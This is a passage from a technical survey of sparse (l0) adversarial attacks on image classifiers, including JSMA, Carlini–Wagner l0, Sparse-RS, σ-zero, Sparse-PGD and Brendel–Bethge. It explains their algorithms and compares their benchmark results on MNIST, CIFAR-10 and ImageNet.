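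2. For every pair of values, add their two derivatives for the target class to get α, and add their derivatives for all the other classes to get β.
3. Among the pairs with α above zero and β below zero, pick the one with the largest −αβ.
4. Raise both values to 1 and remove them from the search.
5. Repeat until the classifier outputs the target label or the attack reaches its limit on changed values.

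The attack uses pairs because few single values pass both tests in step 3. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one value has derivatives of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, and a second has −0.5 and −6. Each fails one test, but together they give α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair passes both.

The main experiment used 30,000 MNIST images and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong digits, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels (112 of 784). JSMA succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed 32 pixels on average in successful attacks. Each attack took less than a second. A version that darkened pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

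These changes are easy to see, but they usually leave the digit readable. Papernot and colleagues showed digits to online participants, who correctly identified 95% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those in which the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% of those with more changes.

JSMA scales badly because the number of pairs it compares at each step grows with the square of the number of values in the image. A 299 × 299 ImageNet image has about 36 billion pairs. Carlini and Wagner therefore counted JSMA as always failing on ImageNet. They also found that its success rate dropped sharply without the pair search.

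They also criticised β for treating every wrong class alike. If a change would raise the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's by 15, JSMA rejects it, even though that class's logit is too low for the increase to affect the classification.

### Carlini–Wagner l0: removing pixels one at a time

Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack instead starts by letting every pixel change, then uses their l2 attack to find which pixels it can leave unchanged.

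1. Run the l2 attack on the pixels that are still allowed to change.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of the loss f at the adversarial image, to estimate how much that change helped.
3. Return the least useful pixel to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Run the l2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution.
5. Stop when the l2 attack fails, and return the last image that worked.

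The attack freezes the pixel that contributes least, which isn't always the one that changed least. It estimates a pixel's contribution by multiplying the change by the gradient. A change of 0.3 where the gradient is 0.1 contributes about 0.03, while a change of 0.05 where the gradient is 2 contributes about 0.1, so the attack freezes the first pixel. When Carlini and Wagner froze the pixel with the smallest change instead, the final perturbations had 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

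Each run of the l2 attack also needs a weight c. The l0 attack starts with c at 0.0001 and doubles it until the run succeeds or c exceeds 10¹⁰.

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on 1,000 images from each dataset, with no limit on the number of pixels it could change. The table gives the mean number of pixels changed for a random target, using the better of two JSMA versions for each dataset.

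| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 45 | 58 | failed |
| Carlini–Wagner l0 | 16 | 13 | 410 |

Both attacks succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the Carlini–Wagner attack also did so on ImageNet, where 410 pixels are about 0.5% of the image. The comparison is cleaner on MNIST because JSMA treats the colour channels of a CIFAR-10 pixel separately. JSMA's average of 45 pixels on MNIST is higher than the 32 that Papernot and colleagues reported, partly because their figure excludes images that would have needed more than 112 pixels changed.

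The Carlini–Wagner attack was 2 to 10 times slower than an optimised JSMA, but took no more than a few minutes per image. It did less well when Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, tested a CleverHans implementation on a different MNIST network, accepting any wrong label. It took 300 seconds per image, failed on 12% of them and changed 46 pixels on average, compared with 8.5 when Carlini and Wagner aimed at the easiest wrong digit. The difference could come from the network, the implementation or the settings.

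### The one-pixel attack

An attack that changes only one pixel doesn't have to search combinations of pixels. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) studied this case in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, using differential evolution, a search method that needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

Each candidate consists of a pixel's two coordinates and its three colour values. The attack starts with 400 random candidates and creates 400 new ones in each generation by combining existing ones. A new candidate replaces its parent if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. The search runs for up to 100 generations.

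The paper's best-known results are success rates of 63.5% to 72.9% on three CIFAR-10 networks. Those tests used Kaggle's version of the dataset, which contains blurred, rotated and otherwise altered images, and they included images the networks already misclassified. On correctly classified images from the original test set, the success rates were 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4%. On 150 ImageNet images, the attack fooled AlexNet, an older network, 16% of the time.

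Differential evolution may be more complex than the problem requires. It took an average of 12,400 to 20,000 queries on the three Kaggle-tested networks, while trying the eight extreme colours (each channel at 0 or 1) on all 1,024 pixels would take 8,192 queries.

### CornerSearch and PGD-l0

Croce and Hein's CornerSearch begins with that exhaustive test. It ranks the single-pixel changes by how far each moves the logits toward a mistake, then tries random combinations of the top 100, starting with two pixels and adding more. The highest-ranked change is 199 times as likely to be picked for a combination as the hundredth. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch succeeded on 99.6% of images and needed a median of two pixels, compared with 11 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 47 for JSMA.

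Croce and Hein also adapted projected gradient descent to a fixed l0 budget. Each step of PGD-l0 does the following.

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and divide it by its l1 norm.
2. Move every pixel along it, multiplied by the step size.
3. Clip all values to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Keep the k pixels that matter most to the projection, and return the rest to their original values.

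In step 4, the attack calculates how much keeping each pixel's clipped change, instead of undoing it, reduces the squared distance to the proposed point. For example, suppose three greyscale pixels have values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, with proposed increases of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 and a budget of one pixel. The first can rise by only 0.1, so keeping its change reduces its squared distance from 0.36 to 0.25, a gain of 0.11. The second can rise by the full 0.4, a gain of 0.16, and the third gains 0.01. PGD-l0 therefore keeps the second pixel's change, although the first had the largest proposed change. This projection is exact even though the allowed set isn't convex.

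With 20 steps and 10 restarts, PGD-l0 took 0.19 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for one pixel budget, while CornerSearch took 3.6 seconds but covered all budgets in one run. When allowed to change 10 pixels, PGD-l0 reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 7.0%, and CornerSearch reduced it to 2.2%. PGD-l0 did better on an undefended MNIST network with a budget of 15 pixels, reducing accuracy to 3.6%, compared with 9.2% for CornerSearch.

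PGD-l0 did much worse than CornerSearch on an MNIST network trained against l∞ attacks. The network kept 60.0% accuracy under PGD-l0 and 0.0% under CornerSearch. The cause is probably the same gradient masking that Tramèr and Boneh found when they ran l1 attacks on such a network.

Both attacks tend to produce visible spots. Croce and Hein therefore tested versions that adjust only a pixel's brightness, and only where neighbouring pixels already vary both horizontally and vertically. These versions need to change many more pixels. The same undefended CIFAR-10 network still had 27.6% accuracy when the brightness-only version of PGD-l0 could change 100 pixels.

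### Sparse-RS: swapping pixels at random

Sparse-RS replaces the gradient with random search. Its l0 version works like this.

1. Choose k pixels at random and set each to a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of them, also chosen at random, and give the same number of new pixels random extreme colours.
3. Run the classifier on the result. Keep the swap if it shrinks the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong-class logit, and undo it otherwise.
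4. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

The attack swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. With a budget of 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, it starts by swapping seven or eight at once, and swaps only one from the 4,000th query onward.

Croce and colleagues compared the attacks on two undefended ImageNet networks with a budget of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of an image. They simplified JSMA so it could run on images of this size. The table gives attack success rates, with images that the network already got wrong counted as successes.

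| Attack | Uses gradients | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, simplified | yes | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| CornerSearch | no | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD-l0 | yes | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Sparse-RS | no | 98.2% | 95.8% |

The attacks were allowed different amounts of computation. PGD-l0 had 2,000 steps, or 4,000 forward and backward passes, while Sparse-RS had up to 10,000 forward passes. Sparse-RS rarely needed that many, with a median of 88 queries on VGG-16 and 150 on ResNet-50. CornerSearch used about 600,000 queries and was so slow that Croce and colleagues tested it on only 100 images instead of 500.

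Targeted attacks were harder. With 150 pixels and up to 100,000 queries, Sparse-RS reached a random target on 98.2% of images for VGG-16, but needed 9,895 queries on average, and on 95.6% for ResNet-50, where it needed 14,470. PGD-l0 succeeded on 62.8% and 67.8%, respectively.

Sparse-RS had a smaller advantage over gradient attacks when the budget counted values. In untargeted attacks with 50 values, it reached 92.8% and 88.8%, compared with 89.6% and 87.2% for PDPGD, the primal-dual attack that also did well for l1. In targeted attacks with 150 values, PDPGD did better, reaching 94.2% on ResNet-50 against 80.0% for Sparse-RS. Random search was therefore a strong baseline for l0, though not always the best method.

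Sparse-RS is also useful when computing gradients takes too much computation. The MNIST defence ABS runs a long optimisation for every prediction, so earlier tests relied on black-box attacks. When limited to changing 12 pixels, the best of these earlier attacks fooled ABS on 31 of 100 images, and Sparse-RS raised that to 55.

### Why greedy choice and projection get stuck

JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner l0 attack never reverse a pixel choice. JSMA keeps every pixel it has raised to 1 in the perturbation, even if later changes make that pixel unnecessary. The Carlini–Wagner attack can't use a pixel again after freezing it, even if that pixel would work well with the ones that remain.

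PGD-l0 can in principle switch to different pixels, but its projection makes that difficult. Suppose the budget is one pixel, and the current pixel has already changed by 0.8. If the next step would change a better pixel by 0.1, the projection keeps the change to the first pixel and resets the second to its original value. Because the second pixel is reset each time, it never accumulates enough change to replace the first.

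Larger steps make such swaps possible. In their CIFAR-10 tests, Croce and colleagues used a step size that moves the average value by 0.5, half the full range, before clipping. But the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current image, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a step that large.

Sparse-RS avoids both problems. Every candidate has exactly k changed pixels, all set to extreme values, so the attack needs no projection. It runs the classifier to measure the effect of each swap instead of predicting that effect from a gradient. The search can still get stuck when no single swap improves the result, but making larger swaps early on reduces that risk.

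Random search would be hopeless if it had to find the single best set of pixels. Croce and colleagues derive the expected number of queries for a simplified case: a linear classifier whose d input values are all 0 or 1, with one swap at a time. To end up with k values that are all among the m most useful, the search needs on average

(d − k)·k · Σ 1/((k − i)(m − i)), summed over i from 0 to k − 1

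With d = 50,176 and k = 50, finding the exact best 50 values takes about 4 million queries. Finding any 50 of the best 5,000 takes about 2,300, far fewer than testing each value once. Real networks aren't linear, but the low query counts on ImageNet suggest that many different sets of pixels work on them too.

Sparse-RS has remained a hard baseline to beat. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) compared it, with tuned settings, to the older attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels. The table gives robust accuracy for six of their networks.

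| Images used in training | No attack | CornerSearch | PGD-l0 | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 93.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| l∞ attacks | 87.4% | 26.7% | 25.2% | 6.1% |
| l2 attacks | 90.6% | 34.5% | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| l1 attacks | 80.7% | 32.3% | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| PGD-l0 attacks | 90.0% | 24.1% | 61.1% | 4.9% |
| Sparse-PGD attacks | 89.8% | 69.9% | 86.1% | 61.8% |

Sparse-PGD, a newer gradient-based attack, did better than Sparse-RS on some of the l1- and l2-trained networks, but Sparse-RS was still the strongest single attack on the networks trained against l0 attacks.

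All three attacks do almost equally well on the undefended network, so a test on such networks can't show which of them will still work well on a defended one. The gap between attacks is largest on the network trained on PGD-l0, which kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD-l0 but only 4.9% under random search, so the training had mostly made PGD-l0 get stuck.

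## Gradient-based l0 attacks: σ-zero and Sparse-PGD

Sparse-RS uses many queries on pixels that a gradient could have ruled out, while PGD-l0 uses the gradient but has trouble switching to better pixels. Two attacks from 2024, σ-zero and Sparse-PGD, also use the gradient but handle the l0 count differently. σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth function that gradient descent can reduce. Sparse-PGD keeps a running score for every pixel and changes the pixels with the highest scores.

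### σ-zero's smooth count

σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, approximate the number of changed values by

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + δ₂²/(δ₂² + σ) + … + δ_d²/(δ_d² + σ)

where σ is a small positive constant, 0.001 by default. Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a large change. For δ = (0.5, 0.01, 0), the terms are 0.25/0.251 = 0.996, 0.0001/0.0011 = 0.091 and 0. The smooth count is therefore about 1.09, while the true count is 2.

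The smooth count has a useful gradient, unlike the true count. Its slope is 16.5 at a change of 0.01 but only 0.016 at a change of 0.5, so minimizing the smooth count pushes small changes toward zero and barely affects large ones. This suits an l0 attack because the l0 norm counts large and small changes equally. EAD's l1 penalty has the same slope at every size, so it shrinks large changes too.

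The attack minimises

L(x + δ, y) + (smooth count)/d, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

L = max( (logit of y) − (highest logit among the other classes), 0 ) + (1 if the label is still y, otherwise 0)

Dividing by d keeps the second term below 1. L is at least 1 while the label is correct and 0 once it is wrong, so every adversarial image has a lower objective than every image that is still correctly classified. The attack therefore doesn't need the weight c that Carlini and Wagner had to search for.

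While the model predicts the correct label, the logit difference usually determines the step, because the slope of the count term is at most 0.007 on CIFAR-10. Once the predicted label is wrong, L is constant, so only the count term contributes to the gradient. The attack then removes changes until the model predicts the correct label again, at which point the logit difference usually determines the step once more. The extra 1 in L has no gradient, so it doesn't affect the steps.

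### The adaptive threshold

Gradient descent makes small changes smaller but rarely exactly zero. When Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero without its threshold on a CIFAR-10 network, the median perturbation changed 3,070 of the image's 3,072 values. σ-zero therefore sets a change to zero if it is smaller than a threshold τ.

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry, so that the largest entry becomes 1 or −1.
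2. Move δ against this gradient with step size η, and clip the image to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Set every change smaller than τ to zero.
4. Reduce η along a cosine curve.
5. If the image is adversarial, raise τ by 0.01η. Otherwise, lower it by the same amount.
6. Keep the adversarial image with the fewest changed values so far.

The default starting values are η = 1 and τ = 0.3. At that threshold, the perturbation (0.5, 0.01, 0) becomes (0.5, 0, 0), so the number of nonzero components falls from 2 to 1.

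Normalising the gradient also helps the attack remove larger changes. Suppose an adversarial image has two changes left, 0.5 and 0.35. The slopes of the smooth count are 0.016 and 0.046, which become 0.35 and 1 after step 1. With η = 0.1, the changes shrink to 0.465 and 0.25, and a threshold of 0.3 removes the second. If the label is still wrong, the attack has found a perturbation with only one change. If not, τ falls, and minimising the loss starts to restore the removed change or create a better one elsewhere.

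### Perturbation sizes and runtime

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on two networks for MNIST, ten for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet. They used all the test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 images for ImageNet, and gave each attack 1,000 steps. The table compares σ-zero with EAD, FMN and the Brendel–Bethge attack, which here starts from an image that the model already misclassifies. Each entry gives the median number of changed values, with seconds per image in brackets.

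| Network | EAD | FMN | Brendel–Bethge | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 49 (0.47) | 29 (0.21) | 19 (0.77) | 16 (0.31) |
| CIFAR-10, trained on l∞ attacks | 90 (1.92) | 26 (0.59) | 16 (4.68) | 11 (0.73) |
| CIFAR-10, trained on l1 attacks | 800 (0.94) | 52 (0.24) | 34 (5.28) | 32 (0.43) |
| ImageNet, no defence | 460 (4.13) | 12 (0.73) | 7 (232) | 5 (1.18) |
| ImageNet, transformer trained on l∞ attacks | 572 (11.4) | 58 (4.28) | 31 (178) | 23 (5.72) |

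σ-zero needed about as much time as FMN and found much sparser perturbations. Its advantage over Brendel–Bethge is mostly speed. On the l1-trained network, it saved only two values but ran 12 times as fast, and on the undefended ImageNet network it ran almost 200 times as fast.

This ranking can change in a shorter run. With 100 steps, σ-zero's median on the l1-trained network rose from 32 to 43, while Brendel–Bethge's rose only to 37. Cinà and colleagues emphasise that σ-zero still changed the label of every image, but that is easy to achieve when there is no limit on how many values the attack may change.

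σ-zero also outperformed every other l0 attack in AttackBench.

### Whether σ-zero needs tuning

Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero needs no time-consuming tuning. To test this, they varied σ from 0.0000001 to 0.1 and the initial τ from 0 to 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet network, using 1,000 images for each.

For σ between 0.000001 and 0.01, a 10,000-fold range, the success rate within 24 values stayed between 72.0% and 74.8% on CIFAR-10 and between 81.8% and 83.6% on ImageNet, whatever the initial τ. Some results outside that range were worse. The CIFAR-10 rate fell to between 66% and 70% with σ = 0.1, and the ImageNet rate fell to about 75% with σ = 0.0000001.

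The initial τ matters little because the attack can change it quickly. At the starting step size, τ moves by 0.01 per step, so it can fall from 0.3 to zero in about 30 of the 1,000 steps. Cinà and colleagues varied the size of this adjustment on two l1-trained CIFAR-10 networks and got similar results for every setting up to 0.1. Fixing τ at 0.3 lowered the success rate within 50 changed values by one to three percentage points.

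The test therefore supports the claim for these three settings, but it does not cover the initial step size, which may matter more. On one of the l1-trained networks, removing the gradient normalisation, which controls how far each step moves the image, reduced the success rate with at most 50 values changed from 73.0% to 39.8%. The number of steps also matters, as the 100-step runs show. The 1,000-step tests are better evidence that the defaults are good enough, because the same settings produced the smallest median perturbations on all 18 networks.

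### Sparse-PGD: scoring every pixel

Sparse-PGD is a fixed-budget attack. Zhong and Liu write the perturbation as a product:

δ = p × m

The magnitude p holds a proposed change for every colour value. The mask m has one entry per pixel, which is 1 if the attack changes that pixel and 0 if it doesn't. With a budget of 20 pixels, at most 20 entries of m are 1.

Gradient steps can adjust p directly but not the mask m, whose entries are either 0 or 1. Sparse-PGD therefore gives each pixel a continuous score and, at each step, selects the pixels with the highest scores. To compute a gradient for the scores, it treats each mask entry as if it were the sigmoid of the pixel's score. The sigmoid is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1.

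The attack updates the magnitudes with steps of 0.25 along the sign of the gradient, as in an l∞ attack, then clips them to keep the image valid. Zhong and Liu use two versions of this step. The projected version updates only the pixels that the mask selects, and the unprojected version updates all of them. The unprojected version also weights each pixel's gradient by the sigmoid of its score, but these weights are positive and the step uses only the gradient's sign, so they have no effect.

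The table follows three greyscale pixels through one step with a budget of one pixel, assuming that no value reaches 0 or 1.

| Pixel | Loss gradient | Magnitude | New magnitude, projected | New magnitude, unprojected | Score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B | −2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.45 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | −1.00 | −0.88 |

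The mask initially selects A. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its old magnitude predicts how much the loss would rise if the attack applied that pixel's change: 0.05 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.15 for C. B's score rises the most, so the mask switches to B. In the unprojected version, B already has a larger change stored. PGD-l0 would probably have kept A.

The mask can still stop changing, because small changes in the scores often don't change their order. If the attack hasn't succeeded and the mask stays the same for three steps in a row, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores for all pixels but keeps the magnitudes.

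Zhong and Liu added these parts one at a time to PGD-l0 without restarts, on an l1-trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 20 pixels. Splitting the perturbation into magnitude and mask weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy from 49.4% to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered robust accuracy to 33.9%, and redrawing them at random lowered it further to 18.1%. The step sizes mattered far less on this network, where changing either one by a factor of up to 16 kept robust accuracy between 18.1% and 21.0%.

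### Sparse-AutoAttack

The projected version of Sparse-PGD refines the pixels already selected, while the unprojected version explores more widely. Neither is better on every network, so Zhong and Liu combined both with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called Sparse-AutoAttack. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 iterations, and an image counts as robust only if all three fail. The unprojected version runs first, and the others attack only the remaining images.

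Unlike AutoAttack for the other norms, this ensemble uses fixed step sizes and plain cross-entropy loss. Zhong and Liu found that adaptive steps, momentum and the difference-of-logits-ratio loss didn't help with l0.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels for the six networks in the earlier comparison with CornerSearch and PGD-l0.

| Images used in training | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Ensemble |
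|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l∞ attacks | 6.1% | 9.0% | 15.6% | 5.3% |
| l2 attacks | 12.7% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 7.2% |
| l1 attacks | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| PGD-l0 attacks | 4.9% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD attacks | 61.8% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

On the last network, both versions of Sparse-PGD missed many adversarial examples that random search found. The same happened on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at a budget of 200 pixels. A network trained on Sparse-PGD there kept about 78% accuracy under either version but 61.4% under Sparse-RS. Without a black-box attack, the ensemble would have badly overstated both networks' robustness.

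The projected version of Sparse-PGD took 42 minutes to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on the Sparse-PGD-trained network, the unprojected version took 45 and Sparse-RS took 59. The ensemble took 148 minutes, far less than CornerSearch (604) or PGD-l0 with many restarts (750).

Sparse-PGD is also strong in short runs, which makes it practical for adversarial training. Zhong and Liu used 20 steps per training image and a training budget six times the test budget. For each batch, they chose at random between the projected and unprojected versions of the attack. Robust accuracy under the ensemble was 61.7% with random choice, compared with 41.5% with the projected version alone and 39.4% with the unprojected version alone.

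*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that networks trained against a single-step attack overfit to this weak attack and have little robustness under Sparse-AutoAttack.

### Why Sparse-PGD fails on some networks

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) attributes Sparse-PGD's failures to its accepting every step, even one that makes the perturbation worse. The gradient poorly predicts the effect of a change as large as turning a black pixel white. On two networks trained against Sparse-PGD, the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel were negatively correlated (−0.13 and −0.29).

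The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), swaps pixels much as Sparse-RS does but uses the gradient to choose them. It favours new pixels with a large predicted benefit, sets each one to the extreme colour indicated by the sign of the gradient, and usually drops the pixels that seem to help least. Like Sparse-RS, it then runs the network and keeps only the swaps that help.

GRS was stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it on 17 of 18 combinations of network and budget, and significantly stronger on 8. It needs less than half the computation of a full Sparse-AutoAttack run. When GRS accepted every swap, robust accuracy was 9 to 29 points higher. This supports the explanation, although it doesn't fully account for GRS's success on networks where the gradient is misleading.

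Sparse-PGD remains in use for other tests. *USAD* (2026), which presents a method for detecting adversarial images, uses it with budgets of 10 to 100 pixels.

### Comparing the two attacks

In the original papers, Cinà and colleagues count the colour values that σ-zero changes, while Zhong and Liu count the pixels that Sparse-PGD changes. A pixel budget is looser on colour images, so comparing σ-zero's success rate at 24 values with Sparse-PGD's at 20 pixels doesn't establish which attack is stronger.

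Cinà and colleagues made the comparison fair in this respect by measuring both attacks' budgets in values. They gave σ-zero, PGD-l0 and Sparse-PGD 1,000 steps each, and Sparse-RS 2,000 because it needs no backward passes. The table gives attack success rates, with the better version of Sparse-PGD for each network.

| Network | Budget in values | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
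| CIFAR-10, trained on l∞ attacks | 24 | 72.5% | 66.4% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on l1 attacks | 24 | 30.9% | 36.2% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10, another l1-trained network | 24 | 49.4% | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| ImageNet, no defence | 100 | 89.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet, transformer trained on l∞ attacks | 100 | 45.9% | 66.3% | 78.8% |

The paper says that σ-zero won in 17 of 18 configurations. At the smallest budget for each dataset, its tables show σ-zero ahead on 13 of the 18 networks and behind on the other five by less than a percentage point. σ-zero's lead is clearest on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, more computation helps Sparse-RS catch up. Against the l∞-trained network in the table, Sparse-RS succeeded on 82.9% of images with 10,000 queries, while σ-zero succeeded on 80.9% with 5,000 steps.

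These results don't show that σ-zero would do better with a pixel budget, which is what Zhong and Liu designed Sparse-PGD for. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counted changed pixels for every attack and ran each for 10,000 iterations. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks at 20 pixels, σ-zero left robust accuracy at 19% to 37%, while the projected version of Sparse-PGD reduced it to between 6% and 15%. But σ-zero is at a disadvantage in this test because it treats changing three values in one pixel the same as changing one value in each of three pixels. Even so, σ-zero beat both versions of Sparse-PGD on two of the five ImageNet networks at 50 pixels.

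For colour images, the evidence therefore favours σ-zero when the budget counts values, and Sparse-AutoAttack or GRS when it counts pixels.

### Patches and other groups of pixels

Some attackers can't change scattered pixels. A sticker on a road sign, for instance, covers a connected area. Zhong and Liu extended Sparse-PGD to such cases by scoring positions instead of pixels. A 3 × 3 patch has 900 possible positions on a 32 × 32 image. The attack stamps the patch onto the mask at the positions with the highest scores. A position's gradient is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels the patch would cover. The same method works for rows, columns or any other shape, including letters.

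The ensemble's results with patches suggest that its results with scattered pixels are too optimistic. The table compares the two sets of results on networks trained against scattered Sparse-PGD perturbations.

| Network | Perturbation | Most pixels changed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scattered pixels | 20 | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two 3 × 3 patches | 18 | 46.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | Scattered pixels | 200 | 61.2% |
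| ImageNet-100 | Two 10 × 10 patches | 200 | 10.0% |

Zhong and Liu interpret the drop as a failure to resist a kind of perturbation that the networks had not been trained on. But two 10 × 10 patches change at most 200 pixels, so they are also allowed under the scattered attack's 200-pixel budget. If both tests used the same network, as the identical accuracy without an attack suggests, its robust accuracy at 200 scattered pixels is at most 10.0%, and the scattered search missed most of the adversarial examples. Running the patch version as well would be an easy check on any l0 result.

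Training against patches improved robustness. A CIFAR-10 network trained against 3 × 3 patches kept 72.3% accuracy when attacked with two of them, and an ImageNet-100 network trained against 10 × 10 patches kept 35.8%.

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, take an approach closer to σ-zero's. Their attack, ATOS, has no fixed budget. It minimises the cross-entropy for a target label plus a smooth count of the groups it changes. Each group contributes

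1 − exp( −(sum of the squared changes in the group) / (2σ²) )

This approximates the number of changed values if each value is its own group, and the number of changed pixels if the three values of a pixel form a group. With σ = 0.1, a pixel change of (0.3, 0, 0.1) counts as 0.99 + 0.39 = 1.38 under the first grouping and 0.993 under the second. ATOS starts with a large σ, which makes the count behave like a squared l2 penalty, and then reduces σ in stages.

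ATOS uses overlapping square windows as groups to produce connected regions. With 4 × 4 windows at every position, a pixel that isn't near the border belongs to 16 windows. Also changing the pixel beside it affects only four more windows, whereas changing a distant pixel affects another 16. The penalty therefore favours changes that are close together.

In untargeted attacks on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-152, the pixel version changed 98 pixels, compared with 393 for PGD-l0. On a vision transformer, it changed more pixels than PGD-l0 did, 211 compared with 170. An optional penalty on the largest change makes the perturbation fainter but less sparse. On a CIFAR-10 network, the penalty raised the number of changed pixels from 6 to 48.

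With windows as groups, ATOS succeeded every time. In attacks on ResNet-152 that targeted the least likely class, it changed 1,957 pixels, compared with 2,953 for GSE, an earlier group attack that failed on 0.4% of images. The pixels ATOS changed were also closer together, touching 2,261 of the possible 8 × 8 windows, compared with 5,830 for GSE.

ATOS needs more tuning than σ-zero. Heshmati and colleagues chose its step size and penalty weights by grid search, and several of these settings differ between networks. They didn't compare ATOS with σ-zero or Sparse-PGD. In untargeted attacks, its single-value version changed 141 values on the undefended ResNet-152, while σ-zero's median on an undefended ResNet-18 was 5. The networks and test images differed, but a gap that large suggests that ATOS is more useful for controlling a perturbation's shape than for finding the smallest perturbation.

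## Two attacks that work in every norm: Brendel–Bethge and Fast Minimum-Norm

Most of the attacks so far suit one norm, and adapting them to another requires a new step, penalty or projection. Brendel–Bethge and Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) are minimum-norm attacks that each use one procedure for l0, l1, l2 and l∞, changing only a small part of it for each norm. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which Brendel, Rauber and colleagues introduced in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and works back towards the original. FMN, which Pintor, Brendel and colleagues introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), normally starts from the original image and adjusts its perturbation budget as it runs.

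### Brendel–Bethge: following the boundary inward

An attack that starts at the original image may have to cross a region where the gradient is tiny or misleading. Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a misclassified image instead and stays close to the decision boundary, where they expect gradients to be most reliable. It builds on the Boundary Attack, which *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced for attackers who see only the predicted label. Brendel–Bethge uses the gradient to choose each step, while the Boundary Attack proposes random steps near the boundary and rejects the bad ones.

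1. Find a starting image that the classifier mislabels, however different it is from the original.
2. Bisect the straight line between the two images, for up to ten steps, to get close to the boundary.
3. Compute the logit difference D at the current image and its gradient g, which together give a flat approximation of the boundary nearby.
4. Find the step along this approximate boundary that brings the image closest to the original.
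5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep the closest adversarial image.

If δ is the current perturbation and s the next step, step 4 solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ + s‖ₚ over s, subject to g·s = −D, ‖s‖₂² ≤ r and x + δ + s ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The first constraint puts the new image on the approximate boundary. The second keeps it inside the trust region, where the attack relies on the flat approximation. The third is the box constraint, which rules out changes that clipping would undo. The reference implementation in Foolbox also has an overshoot setting, 1.1 by default, which sets the target slightly past the boundary to keep the image misclassified.

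The versions for different norms differ only in the quantity they minimise, and all of them use l2 length for the trust region. Suppose that, for the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a score of 2, the bisection ends at the perturbation (0.4, −0.8), which lies on the boundary, and each step can have an l2 length of at most 0.3. If we ignore the box, the l1 and l2 versions proceed as follows.

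| Step | l1 version | Its l1 size | l2 version | Its l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.4, −0.8) | 1.2 | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.894 |
| 1 | (0.16, −0.62) | 0.78 | (0.16, −0.62) | 0.640 |
| 2 | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | (−0.08, −0.44) | 0.447 |
| 3 | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.4 |

Both versions move along the same line, but the l1 version stops where the first change reaches zero. The l0 problem is harder because every point within reach of the first step changes two values, so all of them have the same l0 count. But an image has thousands of values, and some of the smaller changes will usually be close enough to zero for one step to remove them.

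General-purpose solvers can handle the l0, l1 and l∞ problems, but Brendel and colleagues found them too slow and numerically unstable for images. They derived their own algorithm for each norm from the dual problem, which optimises a weight for each constraint instead of the step itself.

### Results on six networks

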